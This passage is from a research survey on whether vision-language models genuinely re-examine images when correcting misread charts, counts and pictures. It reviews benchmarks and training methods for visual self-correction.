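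The human critiques may also have included part of the correction. Someone explaining why "the right-hand bar is 51" is wrong will naturally mention that the bar is 57. The model can then copy the new value and redo the sum without looking at the chart. In that case, the large gain shows that the model can use a correct reading, but not that it can produce one.

An experiment with video supports this concern. *ViRectify* (Hei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different kinds of help in revising faulty solutions. The model reached the right answer 27.1 percent of the time when it was correctly told which steps were wrong, but 65.7 percent of the time when it was given a correct written explanation based on the video, without the final answer. When it had to produce this help itself, the figures were 6.4 and 7.7 percent, respectively.

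Shi and colleagues found that marking the wrong step helped even less. On a sample of 200 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 82.5 percent correctly when given the faulty solution, 84.0 percent when the researchers also marked the wrong step, and 90.5 percent when they instead named the type of error. A hint that the solution misreads the image at least indicates what kind of check to make. But the sample mixes all four types of error, so the results don't show how much naming the error type helped with misreadings.

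Critiques from other models may not help. Ding and Zhang asked LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker to revise their finished answers, either on their own or with critiques from one of two critic models. Neither approach reliably improved accuracy, and revising sometimes lowered it. The results were similar with either critic. The critics may have been too weak, since one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, barely beat guessing at spotting planted errors in the side-by-side test.

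In the other experiment, models continued from a corrupted step. LLaVA-CoT both wrote a word such as "wait" and reached the right answer on only about 29 of 1,000 MathVista questions, and VL-Rethinker did so on about 60.

Ding and Zhang did not sort the corrupted steps by type of error, so the number of these that were repaired misreadings is unknown. The model that corrupted the steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, works only with text. It could change a value stated in the solution but could not check the new value against the picture.

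### Turning claims into questions

For the two-bar chart, Wu and colleagues' remedy, LookBack (not to be confused with Look-Back, a later training method), would work as follows.

1. The model goes through the solution step by step and turns each claim that needs checking into a question, such as "How high is the right-hand bar?"
2. It adds the original question, "What do the bars add up to?"
3. It answers each question from the image. The prompt for this contains the image and the question, but not the solution.
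4. It receives the solution again, together with the questions and its new answers, and writes a critique.

If the model now reads the bar as 57, the conflict with 51 appears in writing, where it is much easier to notice. The third step also separates the new reading from the old reasoning, much as the attention firewall in *Recompute or Reuse?* does. An open question such as "How high is the bar?" also avoids mentioning the old value.

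Wu and colleagues tested LookBack with four models. On average, it raised critique scores by 7.1 points on reasoning tasks and by a reported 13.4 points on perception tasks (the individual scores give an average of 13.1). InternVL2-26B had the largest gain on perception, from 15.0 to 37.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, gaining more on reasoning than on perception.

The share of solutions the models rejected also rose, from between 11 and 24 percent before LookBack to between 31 and 34 percent afterwards. About 31 percent of the final answers were wrong.

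LookBack had a smaller effect on repair. GPT-4o's correction gain rose from 28.8 to 34.9, less than half its gain with human critiques. Some failures came from badly worded questions, as when the model asked about "the blue car" in a set of four pictures without saying which picture it meant. LookBack also helped less with faulty reasoning, which a model often can't check by asking simple questions about the image. Since the same model does the second reading, it may misread the bar as 51 again and take this as confirmation.

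### Repair rates for misreadings and other errors

*MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether models repair misreadings less often than logical errors. The researchers collected 800 solutions from four models to 200 mathematics problems, half of them with images, and planted no errors. Each of 17 models then reviewed every solution step by step, corrected any error it found, and continued from there. The researchers had sorted the first error in each wrong solution into one of six types by hand.

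The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions that each model repaired completely. The published percentages imply the group sizes in the second column.

| First error | Solutions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 160 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 13.8 | 26.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 26 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 177 | 29.4 | 48.6 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
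| Calculation | 61 | 32.8 | 67.2 | 18.0 | 26.2 |
| Equation | 49 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 28.6 | 10.2 |
| Problem understanding | 60 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 11.7 |

On average, the three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude) repaired 25 percent of the solutions whose first error was a misreading, 33 percent of those whose first error was logical and 39 percent of those that began with a calculation error. The difference between misreadings and calculation errors is large for Gemini, while GPT-4o's could easily be due to chance. Qwen2-VL-7B repaired misreadings as often as calculation errors and more often than logical ones. Paik and colleagues report that several other small models also did relatively well on the two image-related types, though their repair rates were mostly very low.

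These rates probably depend on the problems as well as the type of error. Misreadings can occur only in problems with images, while calculation errors can also occur in text-only problems, on which the commercial models did much better overall. Scores were the share of wrong solutions repaired minus the share of right ones wrongly faulted. GPT-4o scored 33.8 on text-only problems and 12.9 on those with images, while Gemini scored 45.1 and −8.8. Easier problems may therefore partly explain the higher rates for calculation errors. Most of the solutions each model reviewed were also written by other models, and it may have found these easier to criticise than its own.

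In MMRefine, GPT-4o was both a tested model and the judge, and as judge it agreed with humans only 72 percent of the time. By its count, the tested GPT-4o detected an error in 84 percent of wrong solutions, corrected the error in 43 percent and finished the whole solution correctly in 29 percent. MMRefine counts detection as a success when a model notices an error in a wrong solution, while VISCO's explanation score also requires the model to identify the actual mistake. This difference may explain why the MMRefine results seem to contradict VISCO's finding that critique is the bottleneck. In both tests, GPT-4o often recognized that a solution was wrong but failed to correct it.

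The commercial models repaired about 36 percent of the solutions with text-related errors. Even so, at these repair rates, misreadings would make up more than half of the repaired errors if they were as common as in the sample Wang and colleagues labelled.

The models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. When Paik and colleagues had them reflect on their answers to MathVista, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.7 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 0.2, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by 1.0. On MATH-500, a text-only set of mathematics problems, the three models gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points.

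In *ViRectify*, which tested models with videos, they by contrast identified misreadings more easily than logical errors, and logical errors were also the hardest to correct. The difference may come partly from the questions, many of which concern people's intentions or scientific knowledge. The labels are also less direct, because an AI model marked the faulty steps from written captions of the videos, and people checked a subset. A misreading that contradicts a caption is easy to label, but one about a detail missing from the caption could go unnoticed.

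*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) also reports that, in failed retries, agents lost track of their original task more often than they missed something in the image. They lost track of the task in about 28 percent of 2,000 failed retries. However, these agents were revising multi-step plans, which gave them more opportunity to drift than a model rereading a chart would have.

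There is little evidence on how well models repair each type of error. For still images, it comes mainly from MMRefine, which tested models from 2024. The newer side-by-side test doesn't measure repair, and *MMErroR* measures it only for all error types combined. Lyu and colleagues tested newer models but planted only false readings, with no logical errors for comparison. Their chart results suggest that misreadings are harder to overcome in long solutions. Models recovered from a false value 74.4 percent of the time when the question asked for a value shown on the chart, and 67.7 percent when it took several steps.

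A model can correct a misreading without looking at the image again. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), researchers planted misleading reasoning in open models. The models occasionally corrected it, but often by using general knowledge. One model rejected the claim that a kite was lower than a volleyball in the air, reasoning that kites usually fly high. That reason doesn't depend on where the kite is in the picture.

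## Misreadings that a second look repeats

A model that misreads the second bar of a chart as 51 may still get 51 when it rechecks a reading it has flagged as doubtful. Some misreadings recur on every look and others only occasionally, but many fall in between. A model's chance of reading a given bar correctly might be 90 percent, 30 percent or close to zero.

### Why repeated readings can agree and still be wrong

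Reading a chart again in the same way shows how much the readings vary, which is different from how far they are from the truth. Suppose a model reads the bar n times independently and averages the results. The expected squared error is

bias² + variance / n,

where the bias is the gap between the model's typical reading and the true height, and the variance measures the scatter around that typical reading. If the readings centre on 51 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error is 36 + 4 for one reading and 36 + 0.25 for sixteen. The extra readings only bring the average closer to 51. Voting has the same weakness. A model that reads 51 on 95 percent of attempts will give 51 five times in a row 77 percent of the time, and a user could easily take that agreement for reliability.

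Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, had models convert each chart into a table up to 20 times and took the median of each cell. Their 1,000 test charts had no printed values, so the models had to read heights against the axis. TinyChart, a model specialised for charts, produced at least one differing table for 99.4 percent of the charts. A table counted as different if even one cell changed, however large the table, so the figure doesn't measure how often any single value varied.

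The medians helped less than that variation might suggest. On a score out of 100 for correct labels and values, Seed 1.6 Flash rose from 35.1 to 43.2 and Qwen3-VL from 52.9 to 56.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 with one reading per chart, so most of the charts must have been legible, yet the weaker models still got much of the content wrong after 20 tries. The researchers sampled these charts at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the readings had little room to differ. Charts with more disagreement between readings tended to have less accurate tables, but the correlation was modest. Berkane and colleagues warn that a consistently wrong model can show little disagreement.

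Changing the data is a better way to expose a consistent error. Suppose someone redraws the two-bar chart with every value doubled. A model that first read the second bar as 51 should now read it as 102. If the model always reads 6 too low, it will read the new bar, which is really 114, as 108, and the mismatch reveals the error even if nobody knows the right answer. A model that always reads about 10.5 percent too low will read 102, so doubling won't reveal its error. Adding 100 to every value will, because the model's first reading implies 151 but it will read the new bar as about 140.

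Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* that these two edits together catch every error made up of a fixed multiple, a fixed offset or both, provided the model makes the same error on each chart. An edit misses an error when the two give the same result in either order. Redrawing the chart in new colours doesn't change the values, so it misses every error that doesn't depend on the style. Mixed-up labels are also hard to catch. If a model always confuses bars A and B, swapping those two labels also swaps its wrong answer, so the model passes the check. Moving all six labels along by one place flagged 66 of 150 charts, while swapping two labels flagged 8.

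In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 900 chart questions, and 97 of its answers were wrong even though they stayed largely the same when the charts were redrawn in eight styles. Editing the data exposed 52 of these errors. Asking about the original chart eight times exposed 9 of the 39 errors on which the researchers tried it, at the same rate of false alarms. Some of the 52 were probably occasional misreadings, since a model fails the check if it reads the edited chart differently for any reason. The editing method also needs the data behind the chart, and it detects errors without repairing them.

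### Expectations that override the picture

Some of the clearest persistent misreadings come from pictures that Vo and colleagues altered, such as animals with an extra leg, an Adidas logo with an extra stripe and a Sudoku grid with an extra row. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025. The five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On 91 animals with an extra leg, they averaged 2.12 percent accuracy. Four of the five scored below 1 percent, and 94 percent of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

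The models' average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture, including optical illusions with yes-or-no answers, was 17.05 percent. It rose to 19.75 percent when the researchers asked the models to double-check their answers. In a separate test, the researchers told the models from the start to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, and accuracy reached 18.92 percent.

The second prompt gives better evidence about the cause, because the model failed even with no earlier answer to copy. Deleting its old text or blocking attention to it would therefore not have helped much.

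The models also failed repeatedly on the same pictures. The researchers ran the whole test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 17.89 percent correct per run. If every question had offered that same chance of success on each try, the models would have answered about 63 percent of the questions correctly at least once in five runs, but they did so for only 26.55 percent. On average, a model gave its most common answer to a question 93 percent of the time.

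Those scores are now out of date. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, reached 30.72 percent overall and 84.72 percent on altered chess positions, but only 4.76 percent on the animals. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, using multiple-choice questions with reasoning turned off. The models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent.

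In 77 percent of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9 percent) but slightly below average on altered ones (47.5 percent), so a good score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model is counting.

The difference between 2 percent and 49.5 percent does not measure progress, because the newer set ranges from insects to houses and includes some obvious edits, such as a giraffe with five heads. Accuracy on insects and other bugs was only 20 percent. Models also gave the usual count much more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 percent of answers) than when there were extra parts (22 to 36 percent).

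Alzahrani and colleagues think that a model recognises the subject at a glance and then recalls the count instead of counting. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself must trigger the expectation. They tried four ways of weakening it:

| Remedy | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
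| Warning that some images are altered and counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points |

Each remedy closes about a tenth of the 42-point gap. The attention boost needed people to mark the right region, and the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model, so an automatic version would probably do worse. The researchers conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. That fits the answers the boost corrected, but it left most of the failures uncorrected.

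### Connections that the encoder loses

An expectation can't explain every persistent misreading. Sometimes the image tokens don't carry the information the model needs, or carry it only faintly.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked models to follow a line and list the coloured dots along it in order. GPT-5.4 gave the whole sequence correctly 94.7 percent of the time on loosely wound spirals but 20.3 percent of the time on tightly wound ones, while people stayed near 99 percent. As the spirals tightened, most models jumped outwards to the next turn more often. The order of the dots was arbitrary, so general knowledge gave the models no reason to prefer a wrong sequence.

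To find where the path got lost, the researchers trained linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a line by itself, then the same line with one or two others nearby.

| | Line alone | One line nearby | Two lines nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model traces the line correctly | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Probe finds the colour of the current dot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the colour of the next dot on the line | 57.0% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

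The bottom row comes from the layer of the vision encoder where that probe worked best. The encoder kept the dots but represented the connections between them less clearly as the picture filled up. Doubling the resolution of the spirals didn't help much, so these errors don't come from marks that are too small to see.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the encoder has lost something. With the line alone, the probe found the next dot only 57 percent of the time, yet the model traced the line perfectly. The model must have been using information that the probe missed, perhaps because it was spread over other patches.

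### What current models still misread

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly within a minute. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max, had three tries at each question, which counted as solved if any try was correct. The table shows the percentage of questions solved for some of the 21 abilities tested.

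| Ability | Questions | Best model | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| Reading the content of text | 137 | 45.3 | 31.6 |
| Recognising characters | 484 | 66.9 | 46.5 |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 68.9 | 39.5 |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7 | 51.5 |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9 | 62.6 |

Even the best model got more than a fifth of the chart questions wrong on all three tries. In an earlier round of results, all eight models failed 16 percent of all questions, and 61.8 percent of the counting questions, on every try. These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers removed questions that models found easy. People could also zoom in on the pictures, while some of the models received resized copies.

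A model that fails three times may repeat the same misreading or give a different wrong answer each time. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all twelve attempts. In another, 106 rings share the colour of a marked ring. GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121, and Qwen-3.8-Max counted 39, 34 and 28.

A user who asked about the speech bubble three times would get the same wrong answer each time and have no reason to doubt it. The ring counts differ, so the user could at least tell that something was wrong, but averaging them would be a poor way to find the right number (GPT-6 Astra's average is 85). Asking again can therefore expose a misreading but is unlikely to correct it.

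### How many misreadings persist

Many failures, however, are not persistent, and models often read an image correctly when they start afresh. In the image-swap tests, they could usually read the new picture when they saw it alone. About half of the shortfall in *Humanity's First Exam* came from questions that models got right on some of their attempts. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, models corrected roughly half of their own errors when their old reasoning was removed, so a fresh look may fix many misreadings.

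The studies of persistent misreadings also used pictures that were likely to produce them, such as a five-legged dog, which few photographs show. But ordinary charts and tables can also create expectations. When Vo and colleagues drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern, the models reported that cell correctly 22 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern. Models might similarly misread an unusual figure in an otherwise regular table.

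For charts, *Chartographer* comes closest to measuring how often failures recur. Five GPT models answered questions about original charts and ten altered versions of each. In 321 cases, a model got the original right and at least one altered version wrong, and 67.3 percent of these cases recurred in both of two further runs. The altered version that failed could change from run to run, so this rate doesn't show that the same misreading persisted. About as many cases would have recurred if the models had got each version wrong at random 16 percent of the time. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary chart misreadings return with the same wrong value.

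### Telling lost detail from expectation

Enough fresh readings can show that a misreading is persistent. A model that reads the image correctly more than 14 percent of the time would give 20 wrong answers in a row less than 5 percent of the time. If the wrong answers keep matching the usual count or the expected word, expectation is the more likely cause, while scattered answers suggest that the model can't make out the detail or keep track of it.

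Enlarging a crop tests for lost detail, but it also removes the surroundings. Enlarging the whole picture, or hiding the surroundings without enlarging anything, tests each effect separately. Vo and colleagues found that image size made little difference, while removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent and cut the share of answers that matched the expectation from 75.70 to 35.12 percent. The drop in expected answers was about twice the gain in accuracy, so many of the answers that no longer matched the expectation were still wrong.

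Another of their tests shows this more plainly. They gave o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual count in 13 percent of its answers, down from 97 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18 to 8.30 percent, so it usually miscounted the legs even when it no longer gave the usual number. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81 percent accuracy with the same help, though it might have guessed "five" from the example.

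A probe of the encoder's output can show whether the encoder preserved a visual detail. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, a probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95 percent of the time. The full model was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. Expectation seems to have overridden the available evidence, but part of the model's trouble was extracting a count from the image tokens. It was only 66 percent accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task where it had no expectation to mislead it and the probe was almost perfect. The five-legged animals were also made with an image editor, so the probe may have picked up traces of the editing.

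Vo and colleagues used all of these methods except an enlarged crop of the detail, but not all on the same model. They repeated the readings with two commercial systems and probed a small open one, so their results can't show what caused any single misreading.

For a chart, a simpler test of expectation is to change the label and leave the bar alone. If a model reads a bar of height 57 as 50 when it is labeled "US states", but as 57 when it is labeled "Group B", the image tokens carried enough detail and the label caused the error. Vo and colleagues ran a version of this test in reverse by printing the subject's name above each altered picture. Average accuracy fell from 17.05 to 12.56 percent, although the altered part looked the same.

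## Training and tools that make the second look use the image

Models could probably correct many misreadings by properly re-examining the image, but they seldom do so when they check their own work. Someone else can make them reread the image, for instance by turning their claims into questions or blocking access to their earlier text. Training is meant to make models do this unprompted, and image tools give them something new to look at.

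### How models learn the words of a re-check

Developers usually train models to reason at length in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples. In reinforcement learning, it answers questions, and a reward makes its successful attempts more likely. Either stage can teach a model to write "let me check the image" without teaching it to use the image again.

During imitation, training lowers

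loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where the t's are now the tokens of the example and v again stands for the image tokens. Suppose an example gives the right-hand bar as 57, continues with "Let me check the image again", and then gives the bar as 57 once more. The model can predict the second 57 by copying the first. It learns to write the re-check perfectly well, and almost nothing in the loss pushes it back to the image.

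The tendency to reflect without using the image seems to come from text-only models. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) describes how "slow-thinking" language models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 inspired researchers to build vision-language versions. It finds that the existing versions struggle to use visual information when they reflect, so their reflection degrades into text-only reflection. This would be expected if their training examples came from text-based reasoners, which can check their work only by rereading text. But the finding doesn't establish the cause, and there is little direct evidence that copied examples are responsible.

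Even training examples written for images can express doubts that depend on knowing the correct answer. To train MIRROR, the method that marks doubtful regions of an image, Zhang and colleagues gave a strong vision-language model the correct answers and had it write dialogues between a student and a teacher. A language model then rewrote the teacher's feedback in the first person, so that "Your response is wrong" became "I think my response is wrong". A model trained on these examples learns how to express a justified doubt, but without the correct answers, it has to work out for itself when a doubt is justified.

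Two studies looked at what models had learned from imitation alone. *Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 answers from each of six benchmarks and found that re-checks fairly often just paraphrased the earlier text. For *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tang, Yin and Durrett trained models to point at items in small tables, then tested them on larger tables and on charts. Adding worked corrections to the training examples lowered average accuracy on the unfamiliar images from 24.5 to 22.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 46.5 to 49.9 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the format of reflection but not a robust ability to correct errors.

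### Rewards for the final answer alone

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in all of these studies except MIRROR, samples a group of answers to one question and scores each one. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a model that writes "let me check the image", copies its old value and happens to be right gets the same score as one that reaches the right answer by rereading the bar.

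Tang and colleagues observed how such a reward can affect a model's habit of looking again. They gave models grid maps and asked for the shortest path that reached a goal while avoiding holes. After each proposal, software drew the path on the map as a red line and returned the new picture. The model could then revise its path or stop. The table shows results on maps larger than those in training. Stopping counts as a turn, so an average of 2.00 turns means the model proposed one path and stopped.

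| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: turns | Gain from revising | Qwen3-VL-4B: turns | Gain from revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked corrections | 3.51 | 2.8 points | 4.57 | 11.0 points |
| The same, then a reward for the final answer | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| The same, then Tang and colleagues' full method | 3.39 | 13.6 points | 4.64 | 23.0 points |

Rewarding only the final answer eliminated the second look, even though looking again had gained the larger model 11 points. The small training maps may explain this. On maps of that size, revising had added only 0.1 points for one model and 1.1 for the other, so a model lost almost no reward by stopping without revising. In the pointing task, models trained with the same kind of reward still looked again and improved over the first few turns.

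In these models, the written reflection and the second look disappeared together, because every further turn came with a new picture. VL-Rethinker is closer to the opposite case. Its training forces it to rethink in text, but Tang and colleagues found that its written reflections generally failed to correct its pointing. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4.6 percent on the unfamiliar images, against 8.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. Nobody had trained VL-Rethinker to point, though, so the comparison is better evidence of how far its reflection transfers than of what it learned.

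### Marking the doubtful region

When MIRROR flags something in its draft answer as doubtful, a separate vision-language model, Molmo-7B, locates it in the image, and software marks it with a point, circle or other shape. MIRROR then revises its answer and repeats the process until it no longer requests a mark.

Zhang and colleagues built about 24,000 training examples from public collections of photographs, documents and charts. They kept a dialogue only if the teacher's score rose at every turn and reached the maximum, and the final answer was correct. Another model checked that the marks fitted the text. Three quarters of the final mix were dialogues with corrections, and the rest were plain questions and answers. MIRROR is trained only to imitate these examples, with no reward.

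Trained this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 56.6 to 66.7 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, and from 75.4 to 83.8 percent on V*Bench. Much of this improvement may not come from re-checking. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same examples as plain questions and answers, the model trained on them reached 61.0 on MM-Vet, achieving more than two fifths of the gain. On ChartQA, a set of chart questions, accuracy rose from 86.1 to 87.9 percent, but MIRROR finished 98.7 percent of the questions in one round, so its re-checks can have added at most 1.3 points there.

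Zhang and colleagues compared MIRROR's first and last answers on the 19.8 percent of MM-Vet questions where it took a further round, and counted the changes, which final scores don't show. They did the same for the original model, which had the same loop and tools and a few examples to follow, but not MIRROR's training.

| | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right throughout | Wrong throughout |
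|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the loop | 28.5% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| MIRROR | 69.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

MIRROR corrected nearly all of its wrong drafts here and changed about one in eight of its right drafts to wrong ones. This is real correction, and far more than the untrained model achieved. The sample is small, since a fifth of MM-Vet's 218 questions is about 43.

The drafts themselves deserve a closer look. If re-checking turned 69.0 percent of these answers from wrong to right and 3.5 percent from right to wrong, it added

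0.198 × (69.0 − 3.5) ≈ 13 points

to the overall score. Take those 13 points away from 66.7 and the first drafts would have scored about 54. A variant of MIRROR that answers only once scored 59.9, and the original model 56.6. (MM-Vet gives partial credit, so the estimate is rough.) It looks as though some of the errors that MIRROR corrects are errors it would not have made if it had simply answered the question.

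One possible reason is the training method. MIRROR's loss covers every turn of a dialogue, including the student's flawed first answer, so the model learns to write flawed first answers as well as good corrections. Tang and colleagues avoided this by leaving the deliberately wrong first guess out of the loss.

It's also unclear whether MIRROR or Molmo corrected the perceptual error. One question asks how many points on a blue line have the value 56, and the right answer is three. MIRROR first answered two, then generated a request for a red circle around "each point on the graph with a value of 56". Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful correction, and it is, but Molmo had to locate the points to be circled. DeepEyes, a model trained to zoom in on images, enlarged the same graph and still answered two. The counts on MM-Vet don't separate misreadings from logical errors, so they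 can't show how many of the repaired answers began with a perceptual error like the misread bar.

### Rewarding new visual information

*Reflect to Inform* aims to improve the second reading using the same image tokens, without marks or crops. Lv and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each training question eight times. They then gave the model its reasoning and the image again and asked it to re-check. When the answer was wrong, they warned the model of possible "visual hallucinations or logical errors" and told it to compare its text with the picture. When the answer was right, they asked for further detail or a careful double-check. They kept the re-checks that ended in the correct answer, which gave them about 80,000 examples for imitation training.

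This stage of training excluded questions the model had failed all eight times. These would include most of the questions where it persistently misread the image, so the model practised mainly on errors it already sometimes avoided.

For the reinforcement learning stage, each answer earned

reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × reflection + 0.4 × format.

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reflection is 1 if at least one re-check seems to return to the image and add relevant new information. Format is 0 for a well-formed answer and negative otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns 0.6 if its re-check only repeats earlier text, and 1 if the re-check is informative.

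The judge that decides whether a re-check is informative is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model whose instructions state that it cannot see the image. It can check whether a detail is new but not whether it is true, so a wrong answer with a plausible invented detail receives a reward of 0.4. The accuracy reward discourages invention, since invented details will often lead to wrong answers, but an invented detail does not reduce the reward when the answer is right.

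Re-checks that added nothing became rare after this training. Lv and colleagues also measured how predictable the re-checks were from the preceding text, using the average of −log p per token, where a higher score means less predictable text. Their model's re-checks scored 1.08, compared with 0.66 for Look-Back, a method that trains a model to return its attention to the image at chosen moments. Lv and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign of new visual evidence, but a made-up detail would also be hard to predict.

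ChartQA accuracy rose from 83.7 to 88.8 percent over the whole process, with a 14.8-point gain on questions written by people and a 4.5-point drop on machine-generated ones. The imitation stage accounted for 4.1 of the 5.1 points overall. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, imitation added only 0.4 points and reinforcement learning another 2.9. Lv and colleagues credit the reflection reward for the gain from reinforcement learning, but their comparison adds that whole stage at once, so the gain may have come from the accuracy reward instead.

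They also do not count how many wrong first answers became right. The closest figure covers questions that the model failed on every try after the imitation stage. By the end of training, it solved 68.1 percent of them at least once. However, these were training questions, and some of the recovery would have happened by chance. A model that fails eight times in a row may still have a 20 percent chance of success on each try, which would give it an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight.

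The published examples include corrections of both perceptual and logical errors. In one perceptual correction, the model sees one figure in a painting on a wall, looks again, notices that the figure is holding a child, and changes its answer from one person to two. In a logical correction, the question gives a chord of length 10 and an angle that makes the two radii to its ends perpendicular, and the model wrongly takes each radius to be 5. Its re-check begins "Upon re-examining the image", but it then applies Pythagoras' theorem to information already in the text, which rules out a radius of 5 and leads to the correct diameter of 10√2. Evidently, even a model trained to look again can describe a logical correction as a visual one.

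*Look Again, Think Slowly* first trains a model on examples of visual reflection, then rewards it for continuing to attend to the image as it writes, rather than for adding new information to the text. The trained model, Reflection-V, sustained its attention better than the model it started from. The reward at least depends on what the model computes, not just on what it writes. But Lyu, Shi and Wang found that models could attend closely to the right object and still adopt a false statement about it, so sustained attention doesn't guarantee that a model will correct a misreading.

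### Showing the model where its guess landed

Tang and colleagues' full method uses a reward that wording can't influence. In the pointing task, a model might have to find the bar with the smallest value and give its pixel coordinates. Software puts a red dot at that position and returns a 200-by-200-pixel crop around it. The crop shows where the guess landed but doesn't indicate whether it was right. The model can then move its guess or accept it.

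The method changes ordinary training in three ways:

- The model learns only from a randomly chosen turn onwards. Its earlier mistakes remain as something to recover from, but training doesn't reinforce them.
- Software stores attempts that ended in a wrong answer, removes the decision to stop, and has the model continue from there. Without this, the model would meet fewer and fewer errors to practise on as it improved.
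- A wrong final answer still earns partial credit if the model's guesses moved closer to the target.

After training only on small tables, a model with 7 billion parameters found the right bar in bar charts 57.0 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 46.8 percent when trained with worked corrections and a reward for the final answer alone, 38.6 percent when trained on single guesses, and 15.1 percent with no training. Prompting the untrained model to look at its marked guess did not improve its average accuracy on the unfamiliar images, which stayed at 8.8 percent, and it often repeated the same coordinates.

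In the navigation task, a good part of the improvement comes from correcting errors rather than from better first guesses. Revising added 13.6 and 23.0 points on the larger maps, after subtracting any answers it spoiled. A wrong path may come from bad planning or from misjudging where a hole is, and a red line across the map would help with both.

The pointing results are less clear. When Tang and colleagues added only the stored failures to the smaller model's training, it stopped taking a second look and gave a single guess. Yet its average accuracy on unfamiliar images was 42.6 percent, not far below the full method's 45.7 percent, and it did better than the full method on bar charts (43.9 percent against 33.5). Practice at recovering from mistakes can apparently improve a model's first look without teaching it to correct itself.

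For the two-bar chart, such feedback might be a horizontal line across the picture at a height of 51. The model would only have to notice that the bar rises above the line, which seems easier than reading its height. Tang and colleagues tested pointing and navigation but not reading values, and they note that their method requires tasks where software can draw the model's guess on the image. That is harder to arrange for open questions about photographs.

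### Choosing which answers to check

Rechecking every answer has a drawback even when the model does use the image. An and colleagues tried this without any training, using vision-language models to check labels from a separate image classifier. The classifier proposed its five best labels for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The vision-language model considered them in order and accepted the first to which it answered yes.

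Accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.9 percent when LLaVA-1.6-34B checked every image, but rose to 79.0 percent when it checked only the images the classifier was unsure about. Among images where the classifier gave its top label a probability below one half, accuracy rose from 33.0 to 40.4 percent. In a separate sample of 50 images, GPT-4V rejected about two thirds of the wrong labels and a tenth of the right ones, so a checker like that does more harm than good once the first labels are right often enough.

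The models corrected some perceptual errors here, but the classifier supplied both the warning that it might be wrong and the alternatives. A model that misreads a bar as 51 would have to produce both itself.

### What zooming in adds

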